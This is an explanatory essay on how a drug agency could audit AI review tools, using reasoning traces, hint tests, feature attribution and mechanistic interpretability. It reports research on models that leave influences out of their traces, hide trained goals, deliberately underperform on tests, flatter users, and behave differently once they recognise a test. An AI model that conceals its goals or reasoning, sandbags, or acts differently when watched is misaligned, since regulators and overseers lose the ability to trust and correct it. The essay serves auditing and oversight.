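Some researchers think the hint test is unfair, and their objection is a good reason not to call a model dishonest for leaving out a hint. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that such a trace isn't necessarily unfaithful, since a model's computation may not translate neatly into a series of steps. A reviewer's notes are incomplete too. The test is still useful for an audit because it measures roughly what the auditor wants to know, which is whether the text contains the condition that decided the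 answer.

### Tasks that a model can't do without writing

Korbak and colleagues give a stronger reason to read traces. Most current language models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A result from a late layer can't return to an early layer for further processing unless the model writes it as a token, so any sufficiently long chain of steps has to pass through the text. Models usually write this text in ordinary language because they learned from it, but there is no guarantee that people can understand it.

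METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested this idea in August 2025. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"*, it gave models maths problems they couldn't solve unaided, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a small puzzle. A model that gave the right answer must have used the clue. In 21,272 runs with clues too complex for the models to use without writing out their reasoning, METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

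METR also built an automatic detector that was given the trace but not the clue. It identified 99.3% of the runs in which the model had used a clue, and wrongly flagged about 4% of the runs in which it hadn't. Even a misleading trace can reveal where an answer came from. In an example made up by METR, the clue is "7 + 8 * 2", and the model claims that a dream told it to multiply 8 by 2. The story about the dream is false, but the multiplication matches the clue.

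METR's results call for caution because the models are now old, and METR had to use an unnatural prompt to get them to use the clues reliably, which may have made them mention the clues more often. It is also much easier to notice that a model hasn't solved a hard maths problem than to notice an unstated assumption about dates.

At a drug agency, a model is most likely to need written reasoning for tasks with many steps that build on each other, such as working out a patient's total dose through several interruptions and unit conversions, or checking 61 laboratory rows from 38 patients for matching results. It probably doesn't need written reasoning to choose the word "mild" for a side effect, decide whether a clinic note describes jaundice, or go along with a reviewer's suggestion, so the trace for tasks like these may be little more than commentary.

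If a tool allows its written reasoning to be switched off, an auditor can test whether a task depends on that reasoning. Suppose the auditor prepares 100 laboratory tables with known counts. If the tool gets 96 right with written reasoning and 5 without it, the tool needs the reasoning to do the task. If it gets 94 right without it, the auditor can't assume that the written reasoning shows how the tool arrived at its answers.

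A model that needs to write out its reasoning for a difficult task can still make easy decisions without writing them down. For example, it may need to write in order to work through 38 patients, but it can interpret "met the criteria" as "met them on the same day" without mentioning it. The list of patients would then be a real part of the model's work, but it wouldn't show the assumption behind it.

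### A medical test where necessary reasoning left things out

Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found this kind of omission in a diagnosis task. They gave language models patient descriptions with up to 22 details, including laboratory values, and asked which of 10 thyroid conditions each patient had. They focused on cases where the model had less than a 1% chance of diagnosing the patient correctly without written reasoning.

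To measure the influence of one detail, such as the patient's sex, they removed it from the description and compared the results. Let $p_1$ be the share of correct answers with the detail and $p_0$ the share without it. If removing the detail makes correct answers less common, then at least

$$R = \frac{p_1 - p_0}{p_1}$$

of the correct answers depended on it. For example, if the model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, at least a fifth of its correct answers depended on the detail.

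In the main model tested, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, and an entry about treatment with a thyroid hormone influenced at least 24%. The reasoning traces almost never presented either as a reason for the answer. Just repeating the patient's sex in the opening summary didn't count as presenting it as a reason.

Thyroid disease is more common in women, so using a patient's sex isn't necessarily a mistake, but a doctor who relied on it would normally be able to say so. The team also took traces written without the detail and inserted it only once the model had settled on an answer. This produced 7% of the usual effect for sex and 14% for the hormone entry. The details must therefore have acted mostly by shaping the reasoning as the model wrote it, yet they don't appear in it.

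The largest model in the study had 31 billion weights, far fewer than the leading commercial models probably have, so the rates may not apply to them. But the study shows that an auditor can't treat a trace as complete just because the task was hard. Bürger and colleagues still expect traces to become informative when a model has to spend many consecutive steps on the factor being audited. Traces might therefore be informative for a tool that calculates a patient's dose history, but probably not for one that adopts a time window in passing.

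### Newer models and missing measurements

OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. In its *Safety overview* (2026), the company concluded that it is important to develop auditing methods that rely on more than written reasoning.

Elsa now runs on a Gemini model, so Google's findings matter more to the FDA. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as calling the monitorability of its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, "more challenging compared to past models", though the model's reasoning remains legible. The FDA hasn't said which version of Gemini produces each of Elsa's answers.

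An agency also can't simply look up how far to trust its model's traces. Davies and Bearman found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publishes a full set of tests covering all three ways a trace can mislead. Google DeepMind doesn't systematically report such tests in its safety reports. Developers that do publish figures use different methods, so an auditor can't easily compare different suppliers' models.

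*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes an easier check, in which a language model scores traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). An agency could run this check on thousands of traces and look for a drop in scores after a change of model, but a made-up justification could score well on both measures.

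### What an auditor loses with a summary

Many suppliers show users only a summary of the raw trace, usually written by another language model. Davies and Bearman describe two legitimate reasons for withholding the trace. Competitors could use it to train their own models, and it sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out.

In the liver example, the raw trace might read "Bilirubin on day 64, ALT on day 57, not the same day, exclude." A summary could reduce this to "I compared the liver tests for each patient", which is accurate but useless to the auditor. Summaries also tend to omit alternatives the model abandoned. If the raw trace includes a 30-day window that the model then rejected, the auditor would want to know why.

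An auditor who sees only a summary of the model's reasoning can't tell whether an omission came from the model or from the summarizer. Suppose the raw traces mention a hint in 36 of 60 cases, and the summaries keep the mention in 24 of those. The auditor would see the hint mentioned in 40% of cases, although the model mentioned it in 60%. A summary could also add a sensible reason that wasn't in the raw trace.

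Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give raw, unsummarised traces to qualified third parties, including governments. Developers have already shared raw traces with METR for a pilot risk assessment, and Google DeepMind has said it may grant access for a specific assurance purpose. Both cases concern the risks of advanced models, so a drug agency investigating a miscount would have to rely on its contract for access to the traces, and on having stored them with the rest of the log.

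### Running the hint test on an agency's tool

An auditor can run the hint test without access to the model's weights. In an invented example, the auditor takes 200 questions with known answers from completed reviews. The tool answers each question twice, in separate conversations. One version is neutral, and the other adds a reviewer's suggestion, such as "I think it's two", which is always wrong.

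In 60 cases, the tool gives a different answer to the neutral question but switches to the suggested one after the leading phrase. The auditor reads these 60 traces and finds that 24 mention the phrase as a reason for the answer. The rate is

$$\frac{24}{60} = 40\%$$

With only 60 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 53%.

Some of the 60 answers may have changed by chance, so the auditor asks the neutral questions a second time. If six answers switch to the one the phrase would have suggested, about six of the original 60 changes were probably accidental too. That leaves about 54 changes caused by the phrase. If all 24 mentions are among them, the mention rate is 44%.

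The auditor should define what counts as a mention before reading any traces, since the scoring method made such a difference in Young's study. The definition should distinguish repeating the prompt ("The user thinks it's two") from acknowledging its influence ("The user thinks it's two, so I'll leave out the borderline case"). Two people should score the traces separately and compare their results.

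The 140 answers that didn't switch are worth reading too. *Measuring Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Faithfulness and Verbosity* found that models kept their correct answer despite a misleading cue in 67% to 76% of cases, and that many failed to mention the cue even then. Suppose that 30 of the 140 traces mention the reviewer's phrase and reject it, while 110 ignore it. There are then 146 traces that don't mention the phrase, 36 of them from answers that it changed. The share of changed answers is

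$$\frac{36}{36 + 110} \approx 25\%$$

compared with 30% of all 200 questions. Finding no mention of the phrase in a trace should therefore hardly change the auditor's view of whether it influenced the answer.

The test also shows that an offhand remark changed 30% of the answers. The agency can respond now by teaching reviewers to ask neutral questions, whatever the traces contain.

A rate of 40% for leading phrases doesn't apply to every other influence. For the liver example, the auditor could run a closer test by adding a line to the tool's hidden instructions telling it to pair only same-day results, then checking how many traces mention the dates when this line changes the count. The result would probably be too favourable, because a model can easily repeat a written instruction, while the original same-day condition may have been an assumption that nobody wrote down.

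### What the trace might contain for the missing patient

Suppose the agency has kept the raw trace behind the answer "three". If the trace contains the same-day rule, the auditor has a strong lead and can confirm it by changing the date of the bilirubin test, as before. The trace may also show where the rule came from, such as a reading of "met the criteria" as referring to a single visit.

A trace may show a rule being applied without stating it. For example, the line "ALT 5.1 times the limit on day 57, no raised bilirubin that day, not a case" would be enough for an auditor to identify the same-day rule. The auditor should therefore read how the model assessed each patient, particularly those it excluded. If the trace contains only "I checked all 38 patients and three qualify", the auditor learns nothing new from it.

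A trace can also reach a correct answer through faulty steps. *TRUST* (Huang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) gives a constructed example in which two traces calculate a patient's stroke-risk score and both reach the correct total of 2. One trace applies every rule, while the other skips the rule for ages 65 to 74, which makes no difference because the patient is 58. For a 70-year-old, the same omission would make the score one point too low. An auditor who reads traces only after finding a wrong answer would miss such faults.

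The trace might instead contain a rule that doesn't fit the answer. For example, the rule might allow bilirubin to rise up to 30 days after ALT. An auditor who applies that rule to the 61 rows in the log will count four, but the model's answer was three. Either the model didn't follow its stated rule or it miscounted.

An auditor who can edit the trace can also change "same day" to "within 30 days", delete everything after that point and let the model continue. If the count rises from three to four, the wording of the rule affects the answer. If it stays at three, the model may be using something that isn't in the text. An agency can run this test on an open-weight model, but it would usually need the supplier's help with a commercial one. Seeing what happens inside the model would still require access to its activations.

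A trace would be most misleading if it contained a wrong rule that happened to give the right total, such as leaving out unscheduled visits. That rule sounds reasonable and would explain why the fourth patient is missing, but the earlier test with altered dates already rules it out. An auditor who relied only on the trace would report the wrong fault, and the agency might tell the tool to include unscheduled visits without correcting the count.

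## Looking inside the model

An auditor who has the model's weights and the exact input from the log can recompute every activation behind the answer "three". The activations are hard to interpret because there are so many of them and they are unlabeled. It is easier to start with a small model that works on a table, such as one that ranks trial sites for inspection.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

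In this invented example, a model gives every site 10 risk points. It adds 10 if the site has more than 20 protocol deviations per 100 visits, 4 if staff enter data more than a week late on average, and another 16 if both are true. One hospital has 30 deviations per 100 visits and enters its data ten days late on average, so it scores 40 and gets an inspection, and its managers want to know why.

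SHAP, one of the methods named in the draft Annex 22, compares the hospital with a reference, which here is a typical site with neither problem. It calculates the score for each combination of the hospital's values and the typical site's values.

| Values taken from the hospital | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 10 |
| Deviations only | 20 |
| Late entry only | 14 |
| Both | 40 |

Late entry adds 4 points to a typical site but 20 to a site that already has many deviations. SHAP averages each input's effect over the possible orders of adding them:

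$$\text{deviations: } \frac{(20-10)+(40-14)}{2}=18 \qquad \text{late entry: } \frac{(14-10)+(40-20)}{2}=12$$

The two shares add up to the 30 points that separate the hospital from a typical site. But if the agency instead compares the hospital with a site that also enters its data late, deviations account for 26 points and late entry for none.

LIME, another popular method, makes altered copies of the hospital's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the scores, usually a straight line. It gives more weight to copies closer to the original. If all the copies have between 25 and 35 deviations, the score never changes, so LIME gives deviations no influence. If the copies have 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 deviations and have equal weight, the line rises by 0.78 points per deviation.

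The hospital could therefore be told that deviations explain most of its score or none of it, and both calculations would be correct. In this example, anyone can read the model's rule and see why the calculations differ, but a real model may have hundreds of inputs and no readable rule.

### When the explainer has an interest in the result

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) separates two settings in which people use explanation methods. Developers debugging their own model all want the same thing, so the setting is cooperative. A bank that has refused a loan and a customer who wants to contest the refusal have opposing interests. Without lying, the bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and even the model, and keep whichever result is hardest to challenge.

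In the paper's experiments, four methods gave markedly different explanations of the same prediction by the same model. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, but SHAP explained one of these shared predictions differently for each model. On a breast cancer dataset, SHAP's explanations of a model with 96% accuracy were hard to distinguish from those of the same kind of model trained on random labels, so an explanation can look sensible even if the model has learned nothing.

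Explanations of what would have changed the result, which the EU court favoured in the credit-check case, have a similar weakness. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person in a German credit dataset. In the liver example, an agency could truthfully say that the tool would have counted the fourth patient if ALT had still been high on day 64, but this would make a fault in the tool sound like a fact about the patient's liver.

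Bordt and colleagues argue that nobody can settle which explanation of a model's decision is right, because a complicated model generally has no single true reason to compare the explanations with. They would rather test the model's decisions directly. This is good advice for a sponsor who receives an explanation from an agency, or an agency that receives one from its supplier. An auditor who fixes the method, settings and reference in advance, and runs the analysis independently, can still use SHAP to find things to investigate. But under draft Annex 22 the manufacturer would produce the explanations, so an inspector should ask who chose the settings and when.

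### Breaking activations into features

For a language model, a method like SHAP could estimate how much each word of the input contributed to the answer. It might show that the fourth patient's two results mattered, but not what the model did with them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to describe the steps between the input and the answer.

Some of this work produces only rough maps. *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models* maps where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs. It places most of the medical processing in one of the five, Llama 3.3 70B, in the first half of the layers. An auditor looking for a condition on two dates needs much finer detail.

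A model's individual computing elements, called neurons, each produce one activation. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns across many neurons that tend to correspond to one concept.

A layer with only two activations is enough to show the idea. Say the activations are 1.2 and 1.6, and there are three possible features:

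- "ALT" adds 1 to the first number per unit.
- "Bilirubin" adds 1 to the second number per unit.
- "Same day" adds 0.6 to the first and 0.8 to the second per unit.

The activations could be described exactly as 1.2 units of "ALT" plus 1.6 of "bilirubin", or as 2 units of "same day". Researchers usually prefer the description with fewer active features because it is easier to read, but the model may not use the activations that way.

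Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, find features by training a second network, called a transcoder. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and another part that processes the information at each token. The transcoder learns to imitate the second part using features, and its training minimises

$$\lVert \hat{y}-y\rVert^2+\lambda\,S$$

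where $y$ is the real output of that part, $\hat{y}$ is the imitation, and $S$ grows with the number and strength of active features. The researcher chooses $\lambda$. A higher value gives a shorter list of features but usually a worse imitation.

Anthropic's largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024, had 30 million features, of which only a tiny fraction are active at any one token. To label a feature, researchers read passages in which it is active. If nearly all the passages concern a particular disease, they name the feature after that disease. The label is the researchers' interpretation, and it may be wrong or too narrow.

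### Linking features to an answer

An attribution graph shows how the active features influence one another and the answer. The strength of the link from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

$$A_{s\to t}=a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

where $a_s$ is how active the first feature is and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight of the connection.

A feature for "exclude this patient" might have three incoming links. A "dates differ" feature has an activation of 2.0 and a weight of 0.9, so it contributes 1.8. An "ALT above limit" feature contributes −0.6. An error term, which stands for whatever the transcoder does not reproduce, contributes 0.3. The total is 1.5, with the largest contribution coming from "dates differ". An auditor could then trace the links into "dates differ" back to the laboratory rows.

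Real graphs are much larger. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so software removes the less important ones. With the standard settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of features and other points in the graph to about a tenth, while losing about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. The reduced graph can still have hundreds of points and tens of thousands of links, so researchers group similar features by hand and draw a simplified diagram.

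The graph describes an imitation of the model. When the team replaced parts of a smaller test model with the transcoder, the modified model had the same most likely next token as the original for only 50% of a varied set of prompts, which left out the easiest predictions. To study a particular prompt, the team adds error terms that make the imitation's output match the original's exactly, but the imitation may still reach that output through different steps.

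### Changing an activation to test a cause

Researchers test whether a feature affects the answer by changing it in the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph contained features for Texas, though the prompt didn't mention the state. When the team suppressed those features and activated the ones for California, the answer changed from Austin to Sacramento. This is good evidence that the model identified the state as a step toward naming the capital.

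The same paper has an example closer to drug review. The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant and had pain in the upper right abdomen, a headache, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The question was which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model's answer was visual disturbances, which are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy.

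The prompt didn't mention preeclampsia, but features associated with it were active. Their strongest input came from the pregnancy, followed by the blood pressure, with less from the liver enzymes. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disease were also active. When the team suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder problem.

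A reviewer could learn useful things from this, for example how little the enzymes counted. But this was a textbook case with one clear diagnosis. In another case, the model asked a man with signs of heart failure about chest pain. The question was sensible, but the researchers couldn't tell from the graph whether the model was comparing two diagnoses.

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how the model adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92, while another computed that its last digit was 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard school method of adding 6 and 9 and carrying the 1. That explanation came from what the model had learned about explaining sums, not from the features that produced the answer.

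In a harder calculation, the model had to work out a cosine and multiply it by 5, and the prompt included a user's claim that the final answer was 4. The model's written steps gave the cosine as 0.8, and the graph showed that the model got this number by dividing the user's 4 by 5. In the hint tests, researchers had to infer such an influence from changed answers, but here they could follow it through the computation. However, they had a good idea of what they would find, and the graph couldn't show why the model used the user's number.

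The team estimates that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. This figure can't be read as a success rate for audits, because the researchers chose the prompts and judged for themselves what counted as insight. Most of the prompts in the paper are only a few sentences long. The examples it includes are successful cases, and each reveals only a small part of what the model did.

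### Searching for a goal hidden in a model

Auditing games test whether investigators can find something hidden in a model without being told what it is. In 2025, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit the supposed biases of reward models, programs that score a language model's answers during training. For example, it added chocolate to recipes because, according to its training documents, reward models gave such recipes higher scores. The researchers also trained it not to mention the biases when asked. Four teams with different levels of access then looked for the hidden goal, and three found it.

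The result shows that auditors can uncover a fault the model won't disclose. But four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from that of the teams' skill. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, access to inputs and outputs alone wasn't enough for auditors to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

Lindsey and colleagues later examined the internals of the model with the hidden goal. One feature associated with the biases was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, but in only one of the same texts when the conversation format was removed. When they suppressed the bias features, the chance that the model would start adding an unrequested verse to a poem fell from about 48% to 12%. This is strong evidence that the features help cause the behavior, though the researchers already knew which goal to look for.

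Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or inventing citations. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and had up to ten guesses at its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
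|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus continuing plain text without the chat format | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus having the model write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus choosing the first words of the model's answer | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changing activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the second to fourth rows, another AI model helped write varied prompts. Without that help, the same techniques did no better than chat.

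Tools that use the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had only the weaker training against confessing. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the rate by almost 4 percentage points. Trying to make models more honest did worst because it often led them to admit to faults they didn't have, which misled the investigator.

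In one case, the investigator found a model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs using only chat. A list of the model's active features raised this to 8 runs, because some of the features were about AI governance. But with either of two prompting tools, which don't use activations, the investigator found the bias in 15 runs.

Sheshadri and colleagues used a fairly small AI model as the investigator, and skilled people might get more out of the internal tools. The researchers also trained in the hidden behaviours deliberately, which may make them easier to find than accidental faults. Even so, an agency shouldn't assume that access to weights will help more than better questions. It should also check that its contract permits those questions, because a supplier's ordinary interface may not let an auditor remove the chat format or choose the first words of an answer.

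### Words the model is ready to say

A newer method gives the auditor a list of words for each layer instead of a graph. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, call it the Jacobian lens. It estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation starts with

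$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ denotes the activations in layer $\ell$ at token $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ denotes those in the last layer at the same token or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first alters the second. The team averages it over 1,000 prompts to find what an activation generally leads the model to output. To read an activation, software multiplies it by this average and converts the result into a score for every token in the model's vocabulary.

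The highest-scoring words can describe something that appears in neither the question nor the answer. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, they showed that the model had noticed a bug in some code and recognised suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" indicated that the model had recognised that it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed the activations behind those words, the model sometimes behaved worse. An auditor who plants errors should therefore make the test look like ordinary work.

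For the fourth patient, the list might include "different" or "exclude" at the row with the bilirubin result. That would be a useful lead but wouldn't identify the rule, since "different" could refer to the date, the laboratory or the type of visit. The basic method also finds only concepts that fit in a single token, though Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer phrases. The lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model's layers.

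A word's absence from the lens's output proves little. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the representations that the lens detects aren't involved in most of what a language model does, such as recalling simple facts or using correct grammar, but they matter more for complex reasoning. It isn't obvious whether matching two dates is more like those simple tasks or like complex reasoning.

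### Several explanations for the same computation

In the example with two activations, two descriptions fitted the numbers exactly. Some researchers think this problem is fundamental, because several accounts of a model's internal steps can match its behaviour equally well. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a small artificial model whose real steps were known. The type of transcoder used in Anthropic's graphs replaced a chain of steps with a sum of direct links. Its outputs still matched the model's, and training it to use fewer active features encouraged the mistake.

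This could mislead an auditor in the liver example. The real model might compare the two dates and exclude the patient because the dates differ. A graph with the same fault might link each date directly to the lower count. That graph would predict the right answer but leave out the comparison, which is the step the auditor is looking for.

The original graphs also don't explain why attention moved information from one token to another; they record only what it moved. This gap matters here because matching a bilirubin result with an ALT result from the same day probably depends heavily on attention, since the two results are in different rows. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) has since added a way to explain attention patterns and include them in the graphs. This partly fills the gap, but an auditor would still need to know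 how well the method works on long tables.

The analyst's choices can also change the result. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached conflicting conclusions about how a small network performed the same task. A third study found that both were partly right, but their methods made the results impossible to compare directly. The paper also cites work in which retraining the same feature-finding method from a different random start produced different features. In other work, automatic labelling found apparently meaningful features in models that had never been trained.

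Interventions answer these objections best because they test the original model. If suppressing the "dates differ" features raises the count to four, those features probably matter, regardless of what the graph shows. But an intervention can fail to change the answer even when the explanation is right, because another part of the model may compensate. It can also push the activations into a state that never occurs in normal use. The auditor should therefore vary the strength of the interventions and suppress unrelated features for comparison.

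Researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and Anthropic, have replicated and extended the graph method and published the work on Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability tools. This makes it less likely that the method works only for its inventors, but it doesn't show that a particular graph is correct.

### Auditing the explanation itself

Lan and colleagues want interpretability researchers to develop shared standards for checking each other's findings. Experts would discuss the standards on a public platform, add failed replications and negative results, and revise the standards as methods change. The proposal is partly modeled on GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the quality of evidence, so drug regulators should find the idea familiar.

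They illustrate it with an invented study of a model that reads short patient descriptions and labels possible heart attacks as urgent. The researchers use activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They run the model on a description that includes chest pressure and pain spreading to the arm, then run it again with those symptoms replaced. They copy activations from the first run into the second. If the "urgent" label returns, they conclude that the part of the model those activations came from recognises heart attacks.

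The auditors first fix the model version, software, random seeds and test cases. They read a sample of the descriptions and check that the altered ones still sound natural and lower the number of correct "urgent" labels. Then they repeat part of the experiment with new seeds and get similar results. The study looks sound so far.

But the study measures success only by the probability of "urgent". Suppose the model's scores before patching are 1 for "urgent", 2 for "non-urgent" and 4 for some irrelevant word. The probability of "urgent" is

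$$\frac{e^1}{e^1+e^2+e^4}\approx 4\%$$

If patching lowers the irrelevant word's score to 0, the probability of "urgent" rises to about 24%. "Non-urgent" still leads by one point, as it did before, so the patch hasn't helped the model tell the two apart, even though the effect looks large. In Lan and colleagues' example, the auditors compare the two scores directly and find that several supposedly important parts contribute little or nothing. They reject the study's conclusion, and the hospital can't rely on it until someone repeats the work with a better measure.

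As with a sponsor's statistics, a successful rerun doesn't show that the analysis was the right one. A plan written in advance would help here too, if it specified the measure, the features to suppress and the result that would count against the explanation.

Lan and colleagues argue that minimal, revisable guidelines wouldn't prevent new work, although some critics think the field is too young for standards. They add that waiting would leave a growing number of studies nobody can compare. They also accept that a study can pass an audit and still be wrong. Even if it's enough for a method to work in practice, as another objection holds, someone has to define what working means. For an audit, it should mean that the method finds faults the auditor didn't already know about and doesn't report faults that aren't there.

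### What an inspector would need to find the same-day rule

The inspector would need the weights of the exact model version that answered "three", the complete input from the log, and a way to run the model and read its activations. That access probably means working on the supplier's premises.

The free program *circuit-tracer* can build attribution graphs and run interventions, but only for a model that already has a transcoder. Ameisen and colleagues warn that training a transcoder can take considerable money and effort, although researchers can then use it for many questions. A supplier may already have one for internal research. If the supplier also chooses the settings and labels the features, the inspector gets an explanation from a party with an interest in the result, as in the situation Bordt and colleagues describe.

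The work would require interpretability specialists and someone who knows the trial's analysis plan, and it could take a lot of their time. If each of the 61 laboratory rows takes up 30 tokens, the table alone has 1,830 tokens. With about a hundred active features per token, that makes more than 180,000 active features before pruning. Each graph also explains only one output token. If the model wrote out its reasoning first, it may have excluded the fourth patient hundreds of tokens before it wrote "three", so the inspector would have to decide which token to trace.

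The tests with altered dates make the job easier because they provide two nearly identical inputs with different answers. The inspector could run the model with the bilirubin result on day 57 and on day 64, then use patching to see which activations account for the difference. Let $d$ be the score for "four" minus the score for "three". With invented numbers, $d$ is −2 for day 64 and 3 for day 57. If copying one group of activations from the day-57 run into the day-64 run raises $d$ to 2, that group restores

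$$\frac{2-(-2)}{3-(-2)}=80\%$$

of the difference. The inspector would then know where the model processes the gap between the dates. The altered dates had already shown, at far less cost, that the tool requires both results on the same day.

Looking inside the model would be worth the extra effort if it showed where the rule came from or where else it applied. For example, the inspector could reword the question to say "within 30 days" and repeat the patching, to see whether the model's reading of "met the criteria" causes the same-day matching. If the same features are active when the tool pairs two kidney tests in another review, that is a good reason to check that review's count too.

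The inspector would also need to know how often the method is wrong. A test could plant known counting rules in 40 copies of a model and ask specialists who don't know the rules to identify them. Suppose they name the right rule for 24 copies, a wrong one for 8 and none for 8. They would be right 24 of the 32 times they named a rule, or 75%, with a plausible range of about 58% to 87%. The test should also include copies with no planted rule, to see how often the specialists report one anyway. It would probably overstate the method's accuracy, because a planted rule may be easier to find than one the model learned in ordinary training.

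No drug regulator is publicly known to have inspected a language model's internal computation in this way, either in a sponsor's submission or in its own tools. According to Lan and colleagues, the FDA asks in its guidance on AI in medical devices for clear information about how to interpret a model's output, but doesn't require an explanation of how the model produces it. An agency could first try such an inspection on an open-weight model, using a completed review for which it already knows the correct count.
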